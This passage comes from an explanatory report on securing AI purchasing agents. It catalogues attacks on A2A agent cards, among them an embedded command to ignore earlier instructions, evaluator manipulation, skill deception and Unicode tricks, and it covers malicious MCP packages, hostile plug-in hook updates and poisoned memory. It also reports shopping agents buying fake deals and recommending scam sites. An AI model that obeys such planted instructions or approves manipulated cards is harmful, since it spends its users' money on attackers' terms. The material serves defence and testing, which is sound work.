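| Influence the choice | Indirect injection | A command to ignore earlier instructions and choose this supplier |
| | Ranking manipulation | "The most reliable beans in the trade", with no evidence |
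| | Evaluator manipulation | A note telling security software to approve the card |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | A "price quotation" skill that really places an order |
| | Skill chaining | One skill that reads invoices and one that sends messages, which together could leak the shop's accounts |
| | Out-of-context skills | An offer to transfer cryptocurrency |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | A command spelled with look-alike letters from another alphabet |
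| | Context pollution | Pages of company history around one harmful sentence |
| | URL pivot | An address for orders that leads to an unrelated site |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory details about the company |

Some of these are close to ordinary business behaviour. Most suppliers boast a little, and some have untidy records. This makes it hard to write a rule that stops ranking manipulation without also stopping advertising.

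### Checking a card before the model reads it

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker called SECCARD, which examines a card before it can influence the choice. It has three parts.

The first part is a format check. It discards any file that lacks one of the eight compulsory fields.

The second applies fixed rules. It converts look-alike letters to normal ones, then searches for warning signs such as commands, superlatives, invisible characters, very long descriptions, and skills that share little vocabulary with the agent's description. Each sign adds points, and a total below 3 counts as benign, 3 to 7 as suspicious, and 8 or more as malicious. This part uses no language model, so persuasive wording in a card cannot improve the verdict.

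The third part is the judge, a separate language model with no tools or memory, which reads the card and gives it one of the same three labels. If a hidden instruction makes the judge give the wrong label, the attacker still has no direct way to spend the shop's money. The judge is useful because it can detect manipulation that the fixed rules underrate. The rules rated the Einstein card only suspicious, while language-model judges detected the attempt to steer the choice and rated the card malicious.

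The judge receives at most 6 kilobytes of text, which covers more than 95% of the real cards in full. An attacker could pad a card so that the harmful sentence falls after the cut-off, where the judge would miss it but the shop's model might still read it. The rule about long descriptions should catch some of these cards. An operator could close the gap completely by giving the shop's model only the text the judge received.

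The published results cover only the judge. SECCARD leaves each operator to decide how to combine the judge with the rules, and it does not test whether undetected attacks would fool a purchasing agent.

One test used 60 of the benign real cards and ten altered versions of each, one for every attack in the table. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%).

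In another test, nine models with the same instructions judged 260 bad cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from scratch. The share of bad cards caught, known as recall, ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small model that runs on a local computer, to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. The judges differed most on the subtler attacks. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of the cards with ranking manipulation, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57%, and Mistral Nemo caught 17%. An operator who switches to a cheaper judge could lose most of the protection, even if the rest of the checker stays the same. Newer models are available and may do better.

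### How many alarms are right

The 1.7% false-alarm rate is probably too low. The 60 original cards were supposed to be a random sample of the benign cards in the survey, so a judge's error rate should be about the same on the sample as on the whole set. But Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged 5% of the sample and 26% of the whole set. The other eight judges also did worse on the whole set, though some only slightly. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps, so results on all 310 real cards are a better guide.

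For that test, suspicious and malicious cards both count as untrusted, which gives 28 untrusted cards and 282 benign ones. GPT-5.5 performed as follows:

- It caught 25 of the 28 untrusted cards, a recall of 89.3%.
- It flagged 14 of the 282 benign cards, a false-alarm rate of 5.0%.
- It therefore raised 25 + 14 = 39 alarms, of which 25 were right. That is 64%.

The judge wrongly flagged only one benign card in twenty, but benign cards outnumber untrusted ones by ten to one, so more than a third of the alarms were false.

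This effect grows stronger as untrusted cards become rarer. Suppose only 10 cards in 1,000 are untrusted and the judge's error rates stay the same. It would catch about 9 of the 10 and flag about 49 of the 990 benign cards, so only about 15% of the cards it flagged would be untrusted.

Among the other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 23 of the 28 untrusted cards and wrongly flagged 2 benign ones, so 92% of the cards it flagged were untrusted. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 129 benign cards. These figures depend partly on close calls by the human readers, who initially disagreed about 5 of the 28 untrusted cards.

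A false alarm does the shop little harm if other suppliers are available, because its agent can skip the flagged card and choose another, so the shop could sensibly use a strict judge. The same alarm can harm the flagged supplier much more, especially if many buyers rely on the same judge and all skip that supplier for the same mistaken reason. A registry that screens cards for thousands of buyers should therefore have a person review the alarms and let suppliers appeal.

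### Why a signature does not make a card true

A2A lets a provider add a digital signature to its card. To check the signature, the buyer's software first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that differences in layout don't affect the result. It then verifies the signature with the provider's public key. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the signature comes with an identifier for the key and an address where the software can fetch it.

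The signature remains useful after the card leaves the provider's website. It travels with the card through caches and registries, while an encrypted web connection confirms only which site delivered the card, as explained in the documentation for AG2, a toolkit for building agents.

Signing a card makes it harder for a fraudster to divert orders by copying it. An exact copy still has a valid signature, but its orders go to the real supplier. Changing the address for orders breaks the signature, so the fraudster has to remove it or replace it with one from a different key.

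The buyer's own rules determine whether its software detects a fraudster's card. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* warns that A2A supports signatures but does not enforce them, so software that accepts unsigned cards will accept the fraudster's. If the software accepts any valid signature, it will also accept a card signed with the fraudster's own key. AG2's documentation describes a signature as tying the card to a key that the buyer's software already trusts, so the buyer has to decide which keys to trust before checking any card.

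There is some evidence that optional signing leads to security failures in practice. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested an implementation of the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a separate standard that has since merged into A2A. ACP also made signatures optional, and they found that without strict settings, messages could be altered.

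A break-in at the real supplier's website is harder to detect. If the supplier keeps its public keys on the same site, the attacker can replace both the card and the keys, and the new signature will pass. A buyer who stored the old key might notice the change, but suppliers also replace keys for good reasons, so the buyer has to confirm the new key some other way.

A signature shows who published the card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the beans exist or that the "price quotation" skill only quotes prices. However the keys are managed, they can't protect against a supplier that signs its own false claims. The Einstein card could contain the same sentence and still have a valid signature.

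### A tool with a borrowed name

Tools have the same problem as agents: a borrowed name can mislead careful buyers, as one well-documented case shows. Postmark is a company that sends emails for other businesses, such as receipts and password resets. In 2025, a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages, let AI agents send email through Postmark. Postmark had nothing to do with it and had never published such a package on npm.

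Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, found that the publisher had taken code from Postmark's official code repository on GitHub. For 15 versions the package worked as expected, and developers recommended it to colleagues. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's cybersecurity response team, dates this version to 17 September. A warning, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared in a public database of malicious software on 26 September.

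For those nine days, an affected agent would have seemed to work normally, because each email arrived and the tool reported success. The hidden copies of a shop's emails could have included password resets for its accounts, as well as invoices, which help a fraudster send a convincing false bill.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed. If both figures are right, most of the downloads happened in about a week, and many users may never have had the earlier versions. Koi also sells protection against such packages, although it calls its estimate a guess.

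Deleting the package from npm did not delete it from computers that already had it. Each user had to remove it and change any passwords or keys that had passed through email.

Several plausible checks would have failed here. The publisher used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects, so confirming their identity would not have revealed a problem. Software that searches npm for confusingly similar names would have found no official Postmark MCP server there to compare the package with. The word "postmark" in the name proves little, since legitimate packages also name the service they connect to. A SECCARD-style reading of the tool's description would probably have found only an accurate account of an email tool.

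Postmark advises users to avoid any package that claims to come from Postmark but does not appear in its official documentation. This check would have given users a reason to reject the package from version 1.0.0, long before it did any harm. Comparing the package with the official code on GitHub would also have exposed the line added in version 1.0.16. Users would have to repeat the comparison for every version, and it would not help if the official code itself turned malicious, which is a separate danger with genuine plug-ins.

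### Choosing between the defences

Marketplaces and buyers can combine several defences, but each covers only some of the attacks.

| Defence | Dishonest new supplier | Copied card or borrowed name | Break-in at a genuine supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher | Gives the buyer someone to pursue | Works if the check covers the right to use the brand | No protection |
| Signed card | No protection | Works if the buyer knows the right key | Works if the attacker can't replace the key |
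| Curated registry | Depends on how well the curator investigates | Can refuse duplicates | Can remove the listing once someone reports the break-in |
| Name-similarity check | No protection | Catches near-copies of names it already knows | No protection |
| Reading the card's text | Catches suspicious wording | Weak against a faithful copy | Works only if the new text looks suspicious |

"Verified publisher" can mean that a marketplace has confirmed an email address, a person's legal name, a company's registration, or permission to use a brand. Only the last check would have stopped postmark-mcp. If the marketplace doesn't explain what it checked, the badge may do harm by making buyers less careful.

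A curated registry can apply all the other defences once for many buyers. But an attacker who gets a false card past the curator also reaches all those buyers. In their spoofing test, Li and colleagues assume that the altered cards are already in the registry. The curator also gains power over trade, as Visa and Mastercard do with their lists of approved agents.

Before the shop's agent deals with a supplier or installs a tool under a familiar name, the operator should find that company's official website independently and follow its link to the agent or tool. The operator can then store the exact address and key. This is the most useful step for the shop, and it takes a few minutes per supplier and defeats most copies. It offers little help with a company nobody at the shop has heard of, where the remaining options are references, a small first order, or other buyers' ratings.

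### Fake shops

Most sellers don't have an agent card, so a purchasing agent will often have to judge an ordinary website. Scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real online shops, and shopping agents often can't tell the difference, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026). The data company Spokeo had identified 65 sites imitating 60 brands by 15 November, according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026).

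Podqi, a company that looks for trademark infringement, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands and checked 6,795 answers, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each chatbot answered about the same number of questions, roughly one answer in twenty recommended a risky site.

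Focal News gives a higher figure from Podqi, more than 18% of answers. This can't be the average of the three rates above because it exceeds all of them. The higher figure covers "invalid" sites as well as fake and infringing ones, which may explain the difference. Even the lower figures include sellers of imitation goods and sites posing as retailers that have closed, so they don't measure how often a shopper would lose money. Podqi also has a commercial interest in the problem.

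Large companies seem safer. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 chatbot responses about the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retailers. In Podqi's test, fake sites were more likely to displace smaller brands, so a shop that buys from small suppliers may be at greater risk.

Scammers also exploit familiar names where the real company is absent, as with postmark-mcp. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped trading independently, cloned versions of its shop appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, according to Android Authority.

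An agent that can pay may act on a bad recommendation and lose money without anyone seeing the site. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which AI models recommended an invented company in up to 100% of runs. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 shopping runs with nine models, which bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of cases. Only Claude Opus never did, which suggests that the choice of model matters here, as it does for the judges in SECCARD. However, the operator does not have to leave the whole decision to a model.

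Ordinary software can compare web addresses exactly, so a harness with a list of approved addresses can refuse to pay lookalike sites, however convincing the pages look to the model. Perplexity described us-stussy.com as the clothing brand Stussy's official site and "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items", but the real address is stussy.com. A fake Converse shop used converseshop.us.com, which a person may take for the company's American branch. The end of the address identifies the owner, and us.com has nothing to do with converse.com.

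A supplier that the shop has only just found won't be on an approved list. For new suppliers, Spokeo suggests checking for a missing phone number or business address, prices that seem too good to be true, and warnings from services such as ScamAdviser. An agent can gather this information, but a scammer can easily invent a phone number and set a believable price. The owner could reasonably require the agent to ask before paying a new supplier for the first time. The owner could then call the company on a number found somewhere other than its website.

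## Judging what an agent's track record is worth

Suppose the agent of Beans Direct, the new coffee supplier, has 200 ratings averaging 96 out of 100 and asks for a deposit before each delivery. The ratings could help the shop because they are evidence of how the supplier has treated other buyers, and because they give the supplier something to lose if it keeps the deposit and sends nothing.

### Why a good name keeps a seller honest

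*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies the second effect with a repeated game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. If one player cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. Everyone can see what each pseudonym has done before, and a fixed share of the players leaves after each round.

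If players can't change names, a simple rule keeps them honest. Each player cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheats anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule by cheating gains one extra point now, but has to accept −1 instead of the usual 1 in the next round to return to good standing, a loss of two points. Cheating therefore brings no expected gain if the player has at least an even chance of still being in the market next round.

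Beans Direct's ratings work like this only if the supplier can't easily abandon its name, the ratings come from independent customers, and the agent now asking for the deposit is the one that earned them.

### Starting again under a new name

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. In Friedman and Resnick's game, a player who can change names freely can cheat, take a new name and still find others willing to cooperate, because they treat newcomers well. A harsher rule, under which everyone cheats forever once anybody has cheated, would restore honesty in theory, but in practice one malicious player or one mistaken click would end all cooperation.

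A more reliable solution is to give newcomers worse terms. A new seller might have to accept small orders or low prices until it has a record, and having to start over discourages it from changing its name. Honest newcomers face the same terms. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation. The shop's small first order with an unknown supplier is therefore a reasonable precaution, even though it is unfair to an honest supplier.

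They also consider two ways to welcome newcomers safely. One is an entry fee, which makes each new name expensive but also keeps out honest sellers who expect to earn little. The other is for a trusted organisation to give each person a single, irreplaceable name in each market without revealing who they are. For AI agents, that organisation would have to check the person or company behind the software, because an operator can create as many agents as it likes.

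### How much a seller has to lose

In this invented example, Beans Direct earns $100 a week and holds $5,000 in client deposits. If it kept the deposits, it would lose its reputation and earn nothing for ten weeks while it built a new one, then earn $100 a week again. Losing its reputation would therefore cost it only $1,000, less than the $5,000 it would gain.

A stake can make up the difference: money that the operator deposits with a third party and forfeits after proven misconduct. If cheats are always caught, the stake must be at least $5,000 − $1,000 = $4,000.

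Now suppose that cheats are caught only 80% of the time and lose nothing otherwise. The expected loss has to match the gain:

0.8 × ($1,000 + stake) ≥ $5,000

The stake must then be at least $5,250. In general, it must be at least *G*/*p* − *L*, where *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* is the chance of being caught and *L* is the value of the lost reputation.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Smallest stake |
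|---|---|
| 100% | $4,000 |
| 80% | $5,250 |
| 50% | $9,000 |

Clients can also reduce the gain from cheating by paying smaller deposits. Without any stake, reputation would protect total deposits of up to $1,000 if cheats were always caught, or $800 if they were caught 80% of the time. If the shop and 19 others each pay a $250 deposit, the supplier has a strong reason to disappear with the $5,000, even though each deposit is small. A rating doesn't reveal this total, and *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent that turns a reputation score directly into a payment decision may risk an arbitrarily large sum, so the shop needs a separate limit on what it pays in advance.

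Stakes also cost honest sellers money. If Beans Direct could earn 5% a year on that money elsewhere, tying up $5,250 would cost it about $260 a year, or 5% of its income.

### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

The illustration holds the seller's income and its clients' deposits fixed. A better record would normally increase both, so a reputable seller has more to lose and more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) built a model in *Tempting the Agent* to find out which effect is stronger.

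The model represents reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, *F*, measures how good the ratings are. The maturity, *M*, measures how much evidence supports them, with more weight on recent dealings. Together they determine *v*, the amount of business customers entrust to the agent per period. In each period, the agent either works honestly and chooses how much effort to put in, or cheats once and moves to a worse state.

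| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *f* | Fee the agent earns on each dollar of business |
| θ | Share of each dollar that a cheat can take |
| *s* | Stake, as a share of the business |
| *a* | Cost per period of tying up each dollar of stake |
| *c* | Cost of doing good work |
| *k* | Direct cost of starting again |
| β | Value today of a dollar earned next period |
| *V* | The most the agent can earn in total from a given state onwards |

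With simplified symbols, and a stake whose cost is proportional to its size, the agent stays honest if:

```
f·v − a·s·v − c + β·V(after honest work)
        ≥ (θ − s)·v − k + β·V(after cheating)
```

The first line is the value of staying honest, which is this period's fees, minus the cost of the stake and of good work, plus the value of the agent's future business. The second is the value of cheating, which is the stolen money, minus the forfeited stake and the cost of starting again, plus the value of any business the agent can still attract.

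The paper's baseline values show how a good reputation can make cheating more profitable than honesty. They are scaled here so that the busiest possible agent handles $1,000 a period. An honest agent keeps 6% of its business in fees, and a cheat can take 70%. Starting again costs $50, and a new name attracts only $10 of business a period. With β set to 0.9, a steady income of $1 a period is worth $10 in total. The example assumes for now that there is no stake and that reputation changes so slowly that a restarted agent never recovers.

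For each $100 of business, honesty is worth $6 × 10 = $60, while cheating brings in $70 at once. Cheating pays only if the extra $10 per $100 adds up to more than the cost of starting again, which is about $45 after subtracting roughly $5 of future earnings under the new name. An agent with $400 of business stays honest, because cheating would gain it $40 and cost it $45. An agent with $500 of business would gain $50, so it cheats, even though it never rebuilds its reputation.

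If β is 0.95, the same steady income is worth twice as much. Honesty then brings in $120 for each $100 of business, so the agent has no reason to cheat at any size. More generally, when there is no stake and reputation changes slowly, temptation grows with reputation if θ is greater than *f*/(1 − β) and shrinks if θ is smaller. In the first case, a stake of 10% would also deter cheating, if tying it up cost 3% a period. Cheating would then gain only $3 more than honesty for each $100 of business, too little to cover the cost of starting again.

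Gatta and colleagues also compare a cheat that must start again with one that keeps its old name and part of its record. Keeping part of the record makes cheating more attractive, and in their numerical runs it generally made cheating worthwhile in a wider range of situations. For example, if Beans Direct cheated one shop and received a rating of zero, its average would fall only from 96 to 95.5. In a marketplace that simply averages ratings, a cheat may therefore lose less by keeping its name than by whitewashing.

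Even when every agent is honest, larger stakes make each dollar of business less profitable, so an agent has less reason to spend money on good work. An agent also makes less effort as its rating rises, because it has less left to gain, but more effort as its record matures. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a stake should be just large enough to prevent cheating.

The model uses chosen values rather than market measurements. It also assumes that a cheat always forfeits its stake and that ratings follow the quality of the work, with no fake reviewers. The simple formula closely matches the full calculation when each deal barely changes a reputation, but becomes less accurate when recent deals count for more. The model also excludes stakes so expensive that honest work loses money, a situation that might encourage cheating. It is most useful as a warning that a good rating can't justify an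 unlimited deposit. Gatta and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of trust mechanisms by Hu and Rong, who argue that reputation may need support from proofs, stakes, validation or other constraints.

### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public records that no single company controls. It went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. It defines three registries:

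- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that its owner can sell or transfer. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists its addresses, including any A2A agent card.
- The reputation registry stores ratings under the agent's number. A customer can add labels and link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. Customers can withdraw their ratings, but the originals remain visible.
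- The validation registry lets an agent ask an independent checker to examine its work. The checker might repeat the job or verify cryptographic evidence of how the agent did it, and then record a result between 0 and 100.

The standard leaves it to separate systems to manage stakes and penalties for the checkers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working validation registry on the main networks by 13 May 2026, so buyers then had only identities and ratings to go on.

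Descriptions of ERC-8004 vary, partly because the rules have changed. The first draft, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published in August 2025, differs from both a later revision on Ethereum's standards site and the software that Xiong and colleagues studied.

| | August 2025 draft | Later revision | Software in use by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number linked to a website and a blockchain address | A transferable token | A transferable token |
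| Rating | An optional number in a file outside the blockchain | 0 to 100, on the blockchain | Almost any number, on the blockchain |
| Who can rate | Customers the agent has authorised | Customers the agent has authorised | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators |

Other differences are harder to explain. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8004 as an interface for token operations with spending limits. Neither the first draft nor the later revision includes such limits, and both leave payments outside the standard.

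Under the earlier rules, a dishonest agent could authorise its own fake customers to rate it, but a stranger couldn't rate it without permission. Under the current rules, sellers can also receive bad ratings from rivals.

The flexible number format makes scores harder to compare. Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100 on the Base network, and 730 of them were revenues. A simple average would mix revenues with customers' scores. QuickNode's explorer website (2026) avoids this by counting only values from 0 to 100 with suitable labels. Websites can therefore show different scores for the same agent, so a buyer needs to know how each one calculates them.

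### How many of the ratings are independent

In a Sybil attack, one party operates many identities that appear independent. Beans Direct's 200 customers might all be the supplier itself.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows why this is hard to prevent without a central authority. One defence is to make every identity solve a puzzle that takes computing power, but an attacker with 100 times the power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 100 participants. If the puzzles don't all have to be solved at the same time, one ordinary computer can solve them one after another under any number of names. Another defence is to let existing members vouch for new ones, but if three members are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who controls three identities can admit as many more as it wants.

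Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks in every ERC-8004 rating on three networks up to 13 May. New blockchain accounts usually need a little money to pay transaction fees, so the researchers traced where each reviewer's account first got its money and flagged groups of reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. They then removed the flagged ratings to see what was left.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
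|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts. For example, a platform might give all its users a small starting balance. The method excludes funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but ordinary accounts can also fund unrelated users. A careful attacker could also escape detection by funding each account from a different source. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

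The largest groups of reviewers moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that agents there commonly use to pay for services.

Even without extreme values, fake ratings can raise an average cheaply. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect scores of 100 needed to reach a target *t* is:

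*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten perfect scores to reach 90, which would cost less than three cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one perfect score. Fake ratings can also lower an agent's score. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and raised it by 11 on Ethereum.

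Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone lost money by relying on these scores. The sums were small, with median payments of $0.70 per agent on Base. Most registered agents were placeholders, and only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the network, had a valid description and listed a service. The study is strong evidence that an open rating system can fill up with unreliable ratings within months. It is much weaker evidence about marketplaces that check their customers' identities and handle their payments.

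The researchers recommend using the median rating instead of the average, limiting the influence of each reviewer and funding source, and requiring proof of a real transaction. A median protects against a few extreme ratings, but not when most of the ratings are fake. Proof of payment helps more, although a seller can pay itself from another account and get most of the money back. For the shop, two references from cafés it can phone may be better evidence than Beans Direct's 200 anonymous ratings.

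### Whether the rated agent is still the one acting

Even honest ratings can mislead if the agent has a new owner. ERC-8004 stores ratings under an agent's ID number, so whoever buys the agent's token also gets its record. A fraudster could buy a well-rated agent, collect deposits for a week and disappear.

Selling a reputation isn't always harmful. Friedman and Resnick describe two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In one, skilled sellers pass their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In the other, the chance to sell a name privately gives sellers a reason to stay honest until they leave the market, when they would otherwise have little reason to protect their reputations.

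Buyers of coffee can check ERC-8004 for a sale of an agent's token, because transfers are public. The registry also clears the agent's payment address when the token changes hands. But a transfer alone is weak evidence of fraud, since some platforms register agents in bulk and then hand them to their users. One account linked to the platform Nookplot passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens. An owner can also sell an agent without a recorded transfer by selling the private key that controls the account. The safest response to a known sale is to give little weight to older ratings until the new owner has a track record.

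A thief who steals an agent's key can use a reputation that took someone else years to build.

Changing an agent's model also leaves no transfer on record. If Beans Direct changes its model, its 200 ratings describe the old agent. The new model may do the job just as well, but buyers can't tell this from the old ratings. A developer in the *ERC-8004* forum discussion raised a similar objection about sales, but went too far in arguing that an agent's outputs after a sale would never match those that earned its ratings. The revision on Ethereum's site has fields for the versions of an agent's communication protocols but no standard field for its model. Operators could publish the date of each model change so that buyers could separate earlier ratings from later ones. Buyers would still have to trust the operator to report every change, or test the agent themselves.

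### What a stake cannot deter

Reputation and stakes influence whoever expects to lose them. The owner of Beans Direct has a strong reason not to steal $5,000 if they expect to lose a $5,250 stake and a good name by doing so. Someone who hijacks the agent can steal the same $5,000 and lose neither, because both belong to the owner, so even a stake ten times larger would not deter the hijacker.

A stake can't directly prevent an accidental change in behaviour either. If a new model starts sending clients' deposits to the wrong supplier, nobody has weighed the gain against the penalty. The operator may not know about the mistake until clients complain.

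The threat of losing a stake does give an honest operator a reason to protect its keys and test new models before using them. A stake can also compensate clients after a hijacking or an accident, if the rules cover such losses and pay the forfeited money to the victims. But a stake large enough to deter the owner may be too small to repay everyone. In the illustration, a $4,000 stake is enough to keep the owner honest if cheats are always caught, because the owner would also lose a reputation worth $1,000. If a hijacker steals all $5,000 of the deposits, the clients can recover only $4,000, because the owner's lost reputation doesn't repay them.

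## Finding the ways an agent can be hijacked

A hijacker risks someone else's reputation and stake, so the wholesaler has reason to care how easily a stranger could take over the shop's agent. The operator can find out by inspecting every place where outside code, access tokens or text enter the agent. The table lists six ways to hijack an agent, starting with those that involve code.

| Way in | What the attacker must control | What the agent then does | What the wholesaler sees |
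|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the harness or a connector | A request or file that reaches the faulty software | Often nothing, because the attacker acts directly | Ordinary activity on the shop's account |
| Malicious plug-in | A tool that the operator installs | Works normally while the tool's own code runs | Nothing, or an order with one wrong detail |
| Hostile update | The next version of a tool the operator already has | Works normally until an event triggers the new code | Nothing, after months of good dealings |
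| Stolen access token | A copy of the token, often from another company's computers | Nothing | A customer who has logged in, perhaps from an unfamiliar address |
| Poisoned memory | Text that the agent saves | Relies on a false fact days or weeks later | A correctly signed order that is slightly odd |
| Hidden instructions | Text that the agent reads while shopping | Proposes the attacker's purchase itself | A correctly signed order that the owner didn't want |

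### A flaw in the harness or a connector

Under MCP, an agent reaches an outside service through a program called a server, which carries out the agent's requests in the customer's account. One server may handle thousands of accounts, so a single mistake in its code can expose many customers.

Mittwald, a German web hosting company, had an MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants to the platform where they manage their sites. Attackers exploited a flaw in the server, compromised 56 customer projects and went unnoticed for eight days, according to Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, adds that the attackers read the session tokens of customers who used the server. A session token shows that someone has already logged in, so the attackers didn't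 need passwords.

The thief didn't need to fool a language model either, so a customer who chose the safest model available and wrote careful instructions could still have lost control of a website. If the wholesaler ran a connector with a similar flaw, the false orders would appear to come from customers who had logged in properly.

It is unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in open-source MCP software. If it was in the open-source software, other companies could have the same flaw. Mittwald's managing director believes the attacker used AI tools because only seconds passed between some steps. This is weak evidence, since conventional scripts are also faster than people, as Martin points out.

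The harness can have similar flaws. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2026 report by Check Point Research on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The report describes how files in a software project could make the harness run an attacker's commands and leak access tokens. A purchasing agent opens price lists and invoices from strangers, so its operator should check which files the harness treats as settings and make sure suppliers can't write to them.

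### A malicious or altered plug-in

Installing a plug-in often means running someone else's program on the operator's computer. That program usually starts before the model chooses any of the plug-in's tools, though the operator may think of the plug-in as just a list of tools.

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (December 2026) reported on servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows computers, they launched a stealer, which searches a computer for passwords and other secrets, and a clipboard hijacker, which typically waits for someone to copy a payment address and replaces it with the thief's. Both kinds of malware launched before the agent's first tool call, so a cautious model couldn't have helped. Checking for borrowed names before installation would have been more useful.

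A plug-in can also wait for a purchase and interfere with it. Mao and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this, which need different defences. Suppose the wholesaler charges $9 a bag. In the first attack, the plug-in reports the wholesaler's price as $19, so the agent sensibly buys from the attacker at $12. In the second, the agent correctly decides to pay the wholesaler $180, but the plug-in sends the money to another account.

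Comparing prices from two independent sources would help against the first attack. The payment system has to guard against the second by checking that the payment matches what the agent decided. AP2 provides such a check, because its payment mandate contains a digest of the wholesaler's signed basket. That check would not detect the false price, since the attacker can sign a genuine basket at $12.

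Attackers can also hijack an agent through a plug-in's description. The harness usually shows the model the descriptions of all installed tools, so instructions hidden in one of them can affect the agent even if it never uses that tool. The operator should read the full description that the model receives as well as the summary on the plug-in's web page.

### An update that turns a trusted plug-in hostile

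The publisher of the postmark-mcp package made it malicious by adding a line of code. Li, Zhang and colleagues studied a less conspicuous method, in which the attacker changes a plug-in's settings but not its code.

Their attack uses lifecycle hooks. A hook is a rule that tells the harness to run a command whenever a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session or the use of a tool. Hooks have many legitimate uses, including keeping logs and checking files after an edit. Here is an invented example in simplified form, for a plug-in that keeps the shop's price list up to date:

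```
Version 1.4
    when a session starts   ->  run refresh-prices

Version 1.5
    when a session starts   ->  run refresh-prices
    before any tool is used ->  run sync-helper
```

The second rule in version 1.5 might be an improvement or an attack, and its name doesn't help the operator tell which. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a useful plug-in with a harmless hook and describes it so that many searches will find it.
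2. The operator inspects the plug-in, approves it and installs it.
3. Later, the attacker publishes an update under the same name with a new hook.
4. The harness loads the new hook on the strength of the old approval. In a test with Claude Code, an update added three hooks, and the harness loaded them all without notifying the user or asking for confirmation.
5. The next time the chosen event occurs, the harness runs the attacker's command.

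The model has no chance to refuse at step 5. Normally the harness carries out what the model proposes, so it has nothing to run if the model refuses. With a hook, the harness matches the event to the rule and starts the command without going through the model, which may never receive any sign that the command ran.

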